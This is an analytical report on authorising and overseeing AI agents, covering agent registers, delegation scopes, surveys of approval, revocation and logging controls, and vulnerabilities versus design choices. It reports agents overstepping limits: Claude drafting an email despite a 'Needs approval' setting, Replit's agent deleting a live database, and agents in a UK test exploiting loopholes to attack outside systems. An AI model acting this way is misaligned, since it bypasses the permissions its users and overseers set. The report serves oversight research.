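| Purpose, in one line written by the owner | Find candidates for the spring warehouse jobs |
| Permissions, no wider than the purpose needs | Read applications for those jobs; invite shortlisted candidates to interviews |
| Expiry date | 31 March, unless someone renews it |

If the agency fills the last warehouse job in February, the agent may go on inviting candidates because nobody has told it to stop. Any colleague who finds the agent can see from its stated purpose that its work is finished. If nobody notices, the expiry date limits the waste to a few weeks.

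Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the system that monitors the agent to write the record of its actions, so that the agent can't falsify it. They want a person's name in the register because a committee can easily avoid responsibility. But they accept that too much personal exposure to blame leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. An owner who faces blame for every bad invitation might forbid the agent from sending any.

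The register is a sensible minimum, though nobody has tested whether it reduces harm, and three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions. It works only if people register their agents, which is hard to ensure when an employee can start one in minutes. Owners may also renew entries out of habit, much as tired users approve prompts. An expiry date in a spreadsheet doesn't stop an agent, so the agency has to connect the register to its login system and make the agent's credentials expire on the same day.

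Singapore's government technology agency is developing an internal register to track the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne. Member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a wider registry that outsiders could use to check an agent's identity and mandate. The government supports the aim but has said only that it will assess whether a national registry may eventually be needed.

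### The comparison with a power of attorney

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the register with a power of attorney, which gives one person the right to manage another's affairs. They write that the law requires a power of attorney to be written, limited, revocable and granted to a named person, and that control handed to AI has none of these features.

That is too sweeping as a general claim. It is true of an agent that runs on a borrowed password with no written scope, but a delegation token can have all four. The comparison also makes the law look stricter than it is, because many legal systems let people give ordinary authority by word of mouth, and an employee often gets it simply by taking a job.

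A power of attorney names the person who receives authority, and that person has legal duties to whoever grants it. An agent can't owe such duties or pay compensation, so the register names an owner on the side that grants authority, who remains responsible for what the agent does. The owner is closer to a manager who answers for a junior employee, except that the employee can also be held responsible.

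The two laws that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite fit especially badly with the register's expiry date. Britain's lasting power of attorney and its Swedish counterpart are designed for people who may become unable to manage their own affairs, so the power has to continue when the giver can no longer supervise it. Under the British law, the giver can revoke it only while still mentally capable. An agent, however, should stop when nobody is supervising it.

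The British law suggests one improvement to the register, which is to let outsiders check it. A lasting power of attorney takes effect only after a public office has registered it, so a bank can check the registration before accepting the attorney's instructions. Tin's proposal is closer to this than an internal agent register, which a bank cannot check. Rosenbacke and colleagues present their historical examples as illustrations and say they do not prove that the same arrangements would work for AI.

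### Deployers' knowledge and developers' defaults

The best argument for leaving the scope to deployers is that the right limits depend on facts only they have. A model developer doesn't know, for example, who may reject a candidate at a particular agency. When Yang and colleagues stated the scope of a task explicitly, permission checkers made far fewer mistakes, and switching to a stronger model did not make up for leaving the scope unstated. A strict default can also keep an agent from doing its job. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues, a ban on consequential actions after any untrusted content stopped the agent from completing most of its tasks. The staffing agent would do even worse under such a ban, because every application comes from outside and would block it from sending invitations.

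But a deployer may not use its knowledge. A small firm may have nobody who can write a formal policy. Many customers will keep the default settings, so a builder that leaves logging off has in effect decided that they will have no records. NIST observes that early deployments have put features ahead of security, and argues that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path".

Consumers have the strongest claim to safe defaults because they see and control less than any of the companies involved, yet may still be liable. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities warned that users of personal agents may be responsible for what those agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law.

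However, developers and builders have an interest in agents that ask fewer questions, because they are easier to sell. A default can also hand over a user's approvals without a real decision, as with Claude Code's auto mode. A safe default should therefore limit what an agent may do until someone with authority allows more.

Some settings suit nearly every deployment, such as a separate identity for the agent, short-lived credentials and a log that is on from the start. Builders can supply these without knowing anything about the customer. Amounts, recipients and approvers depend on the customer, so the builder should leave them blank and block the actions that need them until the customer fills them in. The staffing agent, for example, could rank applications from the first day but send no invitations until the agency had named someone to approve them. This slows setup, and some customers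 will name whoever is doing the setup. Even then, the customer has to choose an approver, and the record can show whom it chose.

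## What surveys of deployed agents find missing

As of early December 2026, no published survey appears to have directly measured how many deployed agents work under a written decision scope, or how many of their actions have a record of who authorised them. To measure this, researchers would have to sample agents in use, obtain each one's scope, and check some of its past actions for the approval and the rule behind each. That would require access to companies' private policies and logs.

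Existing surveys count what is easy to observe, such as the controls described in a product's help pages, the settings a tester can find, or what developers report about their own systems. A low count may mean that products lack a safeguard, or only that their makers haven't described it publicly.

### Documented limits and approvals

The newest survey, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), dates from October 2026 and covers 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. Drawing on the products' privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, it lists every control that lets a user, administrator or developer stop or limit something. Its subject is privacy, but four of its categories match parts of a decision scope.

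| Documented control | Products with at least one, out of those where it applies |
|---|---|
| Limits on the apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Pausing or deleting scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Revoking an agent's access and clearing its working state | 11 of 28 |

Most of these products therefore document some limit on resources and some way to make the agent ask for approval. None of the audit's categories covers spending limits, the purpose of a task or cumulative limits, so it can't show how common those are.

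A product counts if it has one such control, even if the control is off by default. Claude Code, for example, still has a manual approval mode, but auto mode is now the default. Only 40% of the settings had a documented default, so readers often can't tell what happens if they change nothing.

The sample is small, so the revocation figure of 11 out of 28 (39%) has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 24% to 58%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats products as independent although Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each supplied three. The researchers worked from the United States and may have missed controls that companies describe only to business customers.

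The audit's privacy focus matters most in how it treats records. In 13 of 29 products, someone can limit the logs and traces of agent or model activity, and Kochar and colleagues count this as a protection. By default, they would let an agent keep a record of its own actions only as long as the task requires, unless the law requires otherwise. An agent that had booked a trip might then delete the evidence of who approved the booking. A survey of authorisation records would have to count the records products keep, whereas this audit counted the products that let someone limit them.

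An earlier survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), examined the public documentation of 21 agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor. It found configurable limits in 16 (76%), approval of individual actions in 15 (71%), and some way to write a policy in 14. The shares for limits and approvals are within a few points of those in the October audit. But the two surveys cover some of the same products and rely on the same kind of evidence, so their agreement doesn't show that the controls work.

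The figure for policies is the least reassuring because it includes plain-language instruction files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which no software outside the model enforces. Wang and colleagues compare relying on such files to asking the agent to promise to behave.

Only two of the 21 systems, Cursor and the open-source assistant OpenClaw, offered any way to narrow an agent's scope after it had grown. Permissions accumulate as users click "always allow". Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. They attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

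Two of 21 is a much smaller share than the 11 of 28 products with documented revocation. The difference probably comes mostly from definitions, because withdrawing access altogether is easier to provide than reducing it. A user may be able to disconnect an agent from a mailbox but not limit it to reading mail.

Wang and colleagues also report that no production system used a model to check actions against the user's request. That is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's classifier, which predates the survey. They conclude that industry had settled on human approval because it was more reliable, but this explanation has looked much weaker since auto mode became the default.

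### Testing the settings by hand

A documented control may not do what its name suggests. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They looked for each agent's permission settings, gave it tasks, and compared its behaviour with the settings they had chosen.

| Agent | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude, the chatbot | With a tool set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. |
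| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Once a session had access to a folder, the user could not revoke it within the app. |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | It asked before every action that a permission covered, and the user could not approve any in advance. |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | The user could set no permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. |
| Codex | Automated review was off by default, but a user who turned it on had to accept it for every tool in the session. |

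The email draft is the clearest example of a control that exists only in name. A survey of documents would have counted "Needs approval" as an approval gate, but the researchers saw in the browser's developer console that the request to the email tool was marked as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, but the marker shows directly that the system did not ask for approval. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. A draft does little harm, and the researchers don't report that Claude sent an email this way.

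In Cowork, earlier sessions stay in the app's history and still have their permissions if someone reopens them. A user may think those permissions have lapsed, because a new session starts without them. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, a user could permanently remove the old permissions only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

These findings are better evidence about the products than any count of help pages, but they cover only two companies at one point in time. The researchers could not inspect the agents' internal code, and they may have missed some settings. Both companies update their products often, so they may have since fixed some of the faults.

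Research prototypes do no better on revocation. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, so users can't revoke a permission during a session, even if it runs for hours.

They also summarise Zhang and Wang's April 2026 survey of 18 web agents. It found permissions that were too coarse, revocation options that were missing or deceptive, and a mismatch between what users approved during an interaction and what took effect in the system. Such a mismatch would also undermine an authorisation record, because a record of the user's click would describe a different grant from the one the agent received.

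### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey and covers far more than permissions. It describes 30 agents, with 45 fields of information on each. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents. The information stops at 31 December 2025. Its website still presented this edition as current in June 2026, and no newer one appears to have come out since.

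The researchers started with 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, change things outside itself, and be available to the public for general use. It also needed a large audience or a prominent developer. The Index therefore omits agents that firms build for their own staff and specialised agents, such as those for legal analysis.

Seven researchers filled in the fields, each covering certain topics for all 30 agents, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public information. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% of them replied, and companies made substantive comments on the entries for four of the 30 agents.

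#### "None found" and "none"

The researchers give an empty field one of three labels. "None found" means that they found no public information, "none" means that they confirmed the product lacks the feature, and "not applicable" means that the field isn't relevant to that agent. For example, they enter "none found" if they find no mention of a stop button in a company's documents, and "none" only if they have confirmed that users can't stop the agent.

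The survey found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of the gaps are in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries are missing. The business platforms lack 66% of these entries, the browser agents 60% and the chat applications 44%. A business platform may well describe its safeguards in contracts or in documentation for paying customers, so its higher figure doesn't show that it is less safe.

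#### What the Index found on control

| Topic | Finding, out of 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Approvals | Three developer tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. |
| Live oversight | Five let the user watch critical actions as they happen. |
| Traces | Ten show detailed actions with the model's reasoning. Six show a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool calls. |
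| Usage monitoring | Twelve offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit. |
| Stop controls | Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously document none. |
| Guardrails | Eight limit what their tools may do, and nine document a sandbox. Nine document no guardrails. |
| Signed requests | One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests. |

The approval figures from Staufer and colleagues describe typical behaviour in two groups of products, so they don't show that the other 23 agents never request approval. Staufer and colleagues also found approval settings in other products, such as HubSpot's Breeze. It requires approval by default when a business sets up an agent, although an agent that starts automatically can run without it. Surveys that looked for any approval setting found one in about 70% of products.

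The scope matters more when an agent starts automatically. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email or a database change can start an agent, which then works without human involvement. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide in advance what it may do, because it can't ask a user along the way. The Index doesn't record whether these platforms prompt for a spending limit, a purpose or an expiry date during set-up.

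People are most likely to misread the finding on usage monitoring. The field seems to concern how much people use an agent, since a rate-limit notice tells users that they have reached their quota. Whether an agent displays usage doesn't show whether it logs tool calls or records who approved its actions. The published summary also doesn't separate agents that offer no monitoring from those for which the researchers found no information. For both reasons, the figure of 12 can't be used to estimate how many agents lack authorisation records.

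The ten agents with detailed traces come closer to providing an authorisation record, but their traces only log activity. For many of the business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers can inspect individual runs.

The four agents without a documented stop control are Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. According to the totals, six agents are in neither group. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a firm with one faulty agent might hesitate to stop it.

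Figures for guardrails are low partly because some platforms leave guardrails to the customer. Zapier and Salesforce, for example, offer them as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe ways to set up guardrails but describe no sandbox. The protection of any particular agent on these platforms depends on what the customer set up, which cannot be established by surveying the platform's documents.

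ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each web request, which the receiving site can check against OpenAI's public key. Six agents in the Index identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site's log may not show that an agent was involved. The Index is already out of date on this point. Kochar and colleagues report that by autumn 2026 Google was testing signed requests under the Web Bot Auth proposal.

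Staufer and colleagues argue that voluntary reporting has fallen short and that governments may need to require disclosure. Their evidence supports the first claim well, because companies had a public format and were invited to fill the gaps, but few did. It is weaker evidence that the products are unsafe. For example, only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but the researchers accept that the others may have frameworks that haven't been published.

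### An audit of 63 public documents

Documents about agents describe what the agents do in much more detail than how people can intervene. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reports an audit of 63 public documents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The audit recorded each safeguard in each document as clearly described, partly described, clearly absent or too unclear to judge.

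| Safeguard | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Boundaries of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Escalation to someone else | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

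The rows for checkpoints and recovery add up to 62 because each safeguard was irrelevant to one document.

A checkpoint was rated "clear" only if it came before a consequential action, so a general statement that a human is "in the loop" counted as partial. Recovery was rated "clear" only if the document described a way to undo, pause or make up for an outside effect. Retrying the task did not count, because a second attempt doesn't recall an email the agent has already sent.

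Only four documents clearly showed that there was no checkpoint, and only two clearly showed that there was no recovery. The low figures in the "clear" column mostly reflect incomplete descriptions. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback but left out when the review happened, what the reviewer saw or which effects were reversible.

The sample also makes gaps likely. A research paper that introduces a benchmark would not be expected to explain how a customer could appeal against a cancelled booking. The sample includes the 2022 paper on the ReAct method, which is about combining a model's reasoning with tool calls. It doesn't discuss authority, but that is not evidence about any product. The researchers chose documents that described in detail how agents work, and they make no claim about how common any safeguard is in deployed systems.

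One person did most of the coding, and the paper reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. This makes the counts less certain, because many entries are partial. If a second coder had judged half of the 40 partial checkpoints to be clear, the number of clear checkpoints would have risen from six to 26. Traces would still have ranked higher, with 37, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual counts.

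Both the research papers and the other documents clearly described traces more often than checkpoints. Of the 46 research papers, 28 clearly described traces and five clearly described checkpoints. Of the 17 other documents, nine clearly described traces and one clearly described checkpoints. A computer search of the texts also found terms for tools and traces more often than terms for checkpoints, recovery and appeals, with average hit rates of 0.49 and 0.11. This check is limited because the search terms came from the audit's own coding scheme.

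Even when an agent keeps a good trace, review can come too late to prevent some effects. Coding agents often record every edit and command, and a colleague reviews the result before it joins the main project. But before that review, the agent may have run tests that contacted an outside service or exposed a password.

The audit also considers people who never gave the agent a task, a group that product surveys mostly leave out. For example, an agent that changes a group booking may affect a passenger who has no access to its interface or log. Thirty of the documents clearly discussed effects on such people. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and that document was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

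### What development teams report

Companies' developers know about controls that no public document mentions. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 306 survey responses for *Measuring Agents in Production* between July and October 2025 and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and six in pilots.

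Of the deployed agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so 68% represents about 41 systems. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

That is a much more cautious picture than the Index gives of browser agents, some of which users can't easily steer while they run. The two studies cover different kinds of agents. The Index describes products on general sale, while 17 of the 20 teams interviewed had built their own software around the model. About half of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's own employees, who could spot mistakes before customers did.

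In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team limited its agent by laying out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has freedom within each step but can't add a new one. Such a firm has settled much of the agent's scope in code, even if it has no document called a decision scope, so a survey that asked only for written policies would miss these limits.

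Other teams used limits that are familiar from general software security:

- An agent that investigates failures can read live systems but only writes reports for engineers.
- Some agents make changes in a sandbox, where fixed rules check the work before it reaches production.
- One team put an intermediate layer in front of its live systems, so that the agent can't reach their internal details.
- Another gives the agent the same access rights as the user it serves.

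The last of these may still give the agent far more access than one task needs.

"Human intervention" does not necessarily mean approval. In one case study, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer carries it out, so a person clearly decides on the action. In others, experts review the answers an automated judge has low confidence in, plus a random sample of the rest. A person who checks an answer for accuracy may have no view on whether the agent was allowed to use the data behind it. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls involved a human in some way has the same limitation.

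Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of systems rely on people to evaluate whether their output is correct. That figure comes from 31 responses and does not measure the share of agents whose actions need approval.

Developers' priorities may help explain why records receive less attention. 38% of developers named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. Yet 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. Interviewed teams said they put quality ahead of security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access for security. Such restrictions can prevent harm, but they don't record who allowed an action.

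The sample leans towards careful, successful teams. The researchers began with companies in their own professional network and advertised the survey at events and online groups for agent developers. Most of the case study teams were in the Americas, and some companies did not allow interviews. Because the sample covers deployed systems, it excludes projects that firms abandoned after a serious mistake. Pan and colleagues treat the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

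The ten-step figure may also be out of date. The study ended in November 2025, and coding agents can now make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Firms that adopt such agents must either approve more actions or let the agent take more steps between approvals.

### Polls of users and companies

Surveys can show what people find lacking, but they are a poor guide to what products contain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 57.9% of the software practitioners it surveyed wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active and how the agent was using files.

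A practitioner who wants logs may already have them but not know where to find them, or may find them too technical to use. Either problem is serious for someone supervising an agent, but better presentation could solve it without changing what the software records. The interviews suggest that users understand an agent's actions less well when it stops asking for permission. One participant found individual permission messages easy to follow, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once the permission checks were off. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it sometimes created extra files and changed the project's README.

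Large surveys of companies often measure adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That wording covers both a brief trial and an agent that handles thousands of customers. McKinsey, a consulting firm, has a commercial interest in the subject, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype. The figure doesn't measure how many firms run agents without adequate controls.

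Another problem with polls about control is that respondents may not know the answer. An executive who says there is "full visibility" of the company's agents may be thinking of a dashboard. A better question would ask about something the respondent can check, such as whether the company could produce the approval for the last customer record an agent deleted. Even then, companies with poor records would be least able to answer accurately.

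### Undocumented and absent safeguards

How far silence suggests absence depends on how often companies document the safeguards they have. Let p be the share of products with a certain safeguard, and d the chance that a company documents it if it exists. If companies never document safeguards they lack, the chance that an undocumented safeguard is really absent is

(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

Suppose half of all products have an approval prompt, and half (not necessarily the same ones) record which version of the rule applied to each action. Companies might document 90% of approval prompts, because users see them. A product with no documented prompt would then have about a 91% chance of lacking one. But companies might publicly describe only 20% of their internal record-keeping. A product whose documentation doesn't mention rule versions would then have about a 56% chance of not recording them, barely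 more than the 50% assumed at the start.

These percentages are invented, but they show why the same "none found" entry can be strong evidence about a stop button and weak evidence about an authorisation record. The formula leaves out the opposite error, in which a company documents a control that doesn't work as described, as with Claude's "Needs approval" setting.

Code gives more direct evidence than documents, but only if someone checks it for missing records. The 617 findings that Nian and colleagues report from six open-source projects came from a scan for security flaws instead. Determining whether a product keeps authorisation records would require testing a working system. A tester could have an agent perform one action with approval and another without, then ask the deployer to identify the approved action from its records.

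| Source | What it measured | What it found missing | Absent from the product or its documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochar and colleagues | Documented controls in 30 products | A way to revoke access in 17 of 28 | Documents |
| Wang and colleagues | Documented security mechanisms in 21 systems | A way to narrow an agent's scope in 19 | Documents |
| Michael and Roesner | Settings and behaviour of five agents | Permission settings for ChatGPT's remote browser; a way to revoke folder access in Claude Cowork | Product, as far as the testers could find in mid-2026 |
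| Staufer and colleagues | Public information on 30 agents | Usage monitoring beyond rate-limit notices in 12; a stop control in four | Documents for stop controls; unclear for monitoring |
| *When Agents Act Unwatched* | Descriptions of safeguards in 63 documents | A clear checkpoint in 56 of 62; clear recovery in 60 of 62 | Documents, many of which don't describe a product |
| Pan and colleagues | Developers' accounts of 86 deployed systems and 20 case studies | A formal set of test tasks in 15 of the 20 case studies | Product, according to its developers; no figure for authorisation records |
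| *Let the Agent Do It?* | Practitioners' wishes and experiences | Logs and finer permissions that more than half wanted | Neither; it shows demand |

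## Design choices and vulnerabilities

When an agent product has no spending limits or approval records, the remedy depends on whether the gap is a vulnerability or a design choice. The vendor can usually patch a vulnerability for every customer at once. But if the product works as its builder intended, the customer has to add the safeguard or ask for a different design.

The argument that most of these gaps are design choices has three premises and a conclusion:

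1. A vulnerability is a departure from a system's specification that a fix removes.
2. An agent can lack a decision scope, act under a borrowed identity and leave no authorisation record while every component works as specified.
3. Builders could have chosen otherwise, at a known cost.
4. These gaps are therefore design choices.

A gap is a design choice if it would remain even with every component meeting its specification, and if a workable alternative existed when someone built or configured the system. Without the second condition, the gap could also be a problem that nobody yet knows how to fix.

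Suppose an agent books a flight for 700 euros. If the user set a limit of 500 euros and the software failed to apply it, the product has a vulnerability. If the product offers no spending limits, its builder made a design choice. If the user asked for "a sensible fare" and no software could reliably work out what that meant, interpreting such requests is an unsolved problem.

### Attack vectors and architectural problems

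*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) makes a related distinction, starting from a common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands separate from data. Some people expect a similar separation to stop prompt injection, leaving agent security with only familiar tasks such as authentication and password management.

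Tallam argues that architectural problems would remain even if attack vectors were eliminated. Attack vectors are ways for an adversary to subvert an agent, such as hiding instructions in a document or planting false entries in its memory. Architectural problems come from the system's design and can arise without an adversary. They include deciding what authority one agent inherits from another, whether a user may see an answer that combines several sources, and whether a permission is still valid late in a long task.

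In Tallam's example, two agents each retrieve data from a different source, and a third combines the results for the user. Even if nobody can trick any of the agents, the system still has to check that each agent may use its source, that the third may see both sets of data, and that the user may see the combination. Tallam knows of no single technique that solves all these problems the way separating commands from data solved SQL injection.

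This is a convincing argument that fixing prompt injection would not supply missing scopes or records. However, it does not separate vulnerabilities from design choices, because whether a problem requires an attacker is a different question from whether the system departs from its specification.

| | A fix restores the specified behaviour | No such fix exists |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an attacker | A proxy that lets an attacker's software reuse a user's consent | Prompt injection in general |
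| Needs no attacker | A "Needs approval" setting that doesn't ask | A token that covers every file when the task concerns one |

Tallam gives a misconfigured chain of agents as one example of an architectural problem. Under the specification test, it would be closer to a vulnerability, because correcting the setting restores what the designer intended. Another of Tallam's examples, an outdated permission list, is harder to classify because the access checks may all work properly even though the list no longer matches who works on what.

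### Failures in systems that work

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, covers only failures of authority "under valid system operation". It assumes that the infrastructure works and describes five ways in which delegated authority can still fail.

| Authority is not properly… | For example |
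|---|---|
| Bounded | An agent gets wider access than its task needs. |
| Attested | Nobody can link an action to the grant that allowed it. |
| Enforced | The system checks authority at the start of a session but not when the agent acts. |
| Authenticated | The system can confirm which agent is acting but not that it should still be acting. |
| Interpreted | An agent correctly follows a valid instruction, and the result is not what the person meant. |

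All five get worse over time. In what they call "ghost execution", an agent keeps acting on a valid token after the purpose it was issued for has ended. The staffing agent might do this after the agency has filled its last warehouse job.

Bucci and colleagues call these failures a class of "vulnerability" and compare them to a known type of software flaw, in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. But they also say that the requirements for records were outside the scope of existing systems, which they don't mean to criticise. Under the specification test, a system can't depart from a requirement it never had. The term "vulnerability" is reasonable if it means that a system is exposed to harm, but it doesn't imply that a patch is available.

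One case shows how a design choice can turn into a vulnerability. A system signed an agent's permissions and its request as separate documents, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The remedy was a single signature covering both. Signing them separately was originally a choice, and the software presumably worked as its designers intended. After the attack, most engineers would have called it a vulnerability, because it was a specific flaw with a specific repair.

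The draft also identifies an unsolved problem. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check, when an agent acts, whether the person behind it can still redirect or revoke its authority. They call this "subject agency state". Revocation works for a clear event such as a dismissal, but not for someone who gradually loses the ability to manage their affairs and never sends a revocation. No current standard defines a signal for this state, so builders could not simply have avoided the gap.

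### Whose specification counts

A weakness of the argument's definition of a vulnerability is that a vendor could avoid the label by writing a poor specification. Under that definition, a file service that let any visitor read every file would have no vulnerability if nobody had specified an access check.

Security specialists treat a missing safeguard as a security problem, whether or not the design called for it. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a widely used catalogue of software flaws, has entries for missing authorisation, unnecessary privileges and insufficient logging. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks in applications built on language models.

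The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues weaknesses, which are kinds of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities, and it includes mistakes in design. An agent designed without an authorisation check can therefore have a recognised weakness. A separate system, CVE, assigns numbers to specific vulnerabilities in specific products.

It is better to judge a product by what the principal had reason to rely on than by the vendor's internal specification. That includes the product's documentation, the names of its settings and the deployer's own policy. If a setting is called "Needs approval" and the tool runs without approval, the product has departed from this standard even if the specification allows that behaviour. A product that never offered a spending limit does not depart from the standard by failing to enforce one.

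By this standard, a vendor that promises little will have few vulnerabilities. Calling a missing safeguard a "design choice" should therefore not excuse it, since leaving out a basic safeguard can be worse than implementing one incorrectly.

The words "that a fix removes" are also too strict for general use, because a flaw with no known fix can still be a vulnerability. But distinguishing flaws that have a known fix from those that don't helps a customer decide what to do, since waiting for a patch is pointless if nobody knows how to write one.

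### Gaps without a malfunction

The claim that these gaps persist in working systems is strongest for borrowed identities, because OAuth's token exchange standard allows one party to impersonate another. Likewise, an activity log that wasn't designed to record approvals works as intended without them.

Survey counts are weaker evidence for the claim, because most cover only what companies document. Records can also go missing because of a fault, such as a database crash.

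Language models add a further difficulty because they don't have a specification in the way that an access check does. A developer can publish a description of how its model should behave and train the model to follow it. A model that then ignores a clear instruction has departed from the description, but retraining usually makes this behaviour rarer without eliminating it. This unreliability is an unsolved problem, but relying on the model alone to keep to a limit that software could enforce is a design choice.

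### Alternatives and their costs

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, and their findings offer support both for and against the claim that builders could have chosen otherwise. They present least privilege and checking every access as well-established principles, and none of the principles they apply to agents is new. But they believe existing mechanisms don't handle the combination of difficulties that agents create, such as a planner that behaves unpredictably and reads untrusted text. They want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably achieve all three from start to finish.

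Many of the components are available and run with little overhead. Tallam cites a design by Prakash for tokens that carry a record of each delegation. Verifying a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in its test. A protocol by Chen let 79.5% of actions proceed without human involvement, referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%.

The blocked actions could be the largest drawback, depending on how many were legitimate. As with the PCAS rules, a builder can know in advance how much computing a safeguard needs, but often has to test it to learn how much work it will prevent.

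A single safeguard is rarely enough. Tallam cites a study of more than 177,000 tools for the Model Context Protocol in which no single defence covered more than 34% of the threats, while an integrated set covered 91%. Adding only token checks is better than adding nothing, but it still leaves most of the threats uncovered.

Tallam compares authorisation with the encryption of web traffic. Website operators once encrypted only the pages they considered sensitive, but they now encrypt nearly everything because deciding page by page took more work than encrypting all of it. Tallam expects the same to happen with checks on agents. The comparison supports running a check on every call but doesn't extend to the content of the check, because a server can encrypt a page without information about its purpose, whereas an authorisation check requires information about what the principal allowed.

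Teams often make these design choices without considering the alternatives. A team may give an agent a service account because the account already exists, or inherit a default from a protocol whose first version had no authentication. Bucci and colleagues observe that most systems carry on when they can't complete an authority check. They accept that this can be right, for example in emergencies, but want designers to justify it explicitly.

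"Design choice" is still a fair description if it means that someone with the power to decide could have used a method available at the time. This includes oversights, which whoever had that power can correct. But it would be unfair to fault a product released in 2024 for lacking a standard that appeared in 2026.

Stricter rules are not always safer. Bucci and colleagues warn that forbidding agents to delegate any authority leads people to share credentials, because they have no way to grant a narrower right for part of a task.

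### Turning a request into an exact scope

Even if a builder supplies every control, someone still has to state the limits, because deriving them from an ordinary request remains an unsolved problem. PAuth had to ask the user when a task was unclear, and the permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested performed better once the researchers supplied the scope.

The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, compares agents to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend. After reading the prompt from a UK government test in which agents attacked outside systems, Schneier judged that the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

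Nobody can write a list of prohibitions that anticipates every loophole, but designers can choose to list what the agent may do and rule out everything else. For example, an agent that can send data only to three named servers needs no rule against deceiving strangers on a public website, because it can't reach the site. This approach leaves two problems unsolved. It is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, and the agent may still misuse a permitted action.

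### A classification of the main gaps

| Gap | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on amounts, recipients or duration | Design choice | Software can enforce all three once someone sets them. |
| A checkable limit that exists only in the prompt | Design choice | Software outside the model could apply it. |
| An agent that acts under a person's identity | Mostly design choice | Delegation tokens exist, but some websites accept only a person's login. |
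| No record of who approved an action | Design choice | Existing systems can save the decision before the action runs. |
| An approval setting that doesn't ask | Vulnerability | The product does not do what the setting promises. |
| A specific route for leaking data through prompt injection | Vulnerability | The vendor can close the route. |
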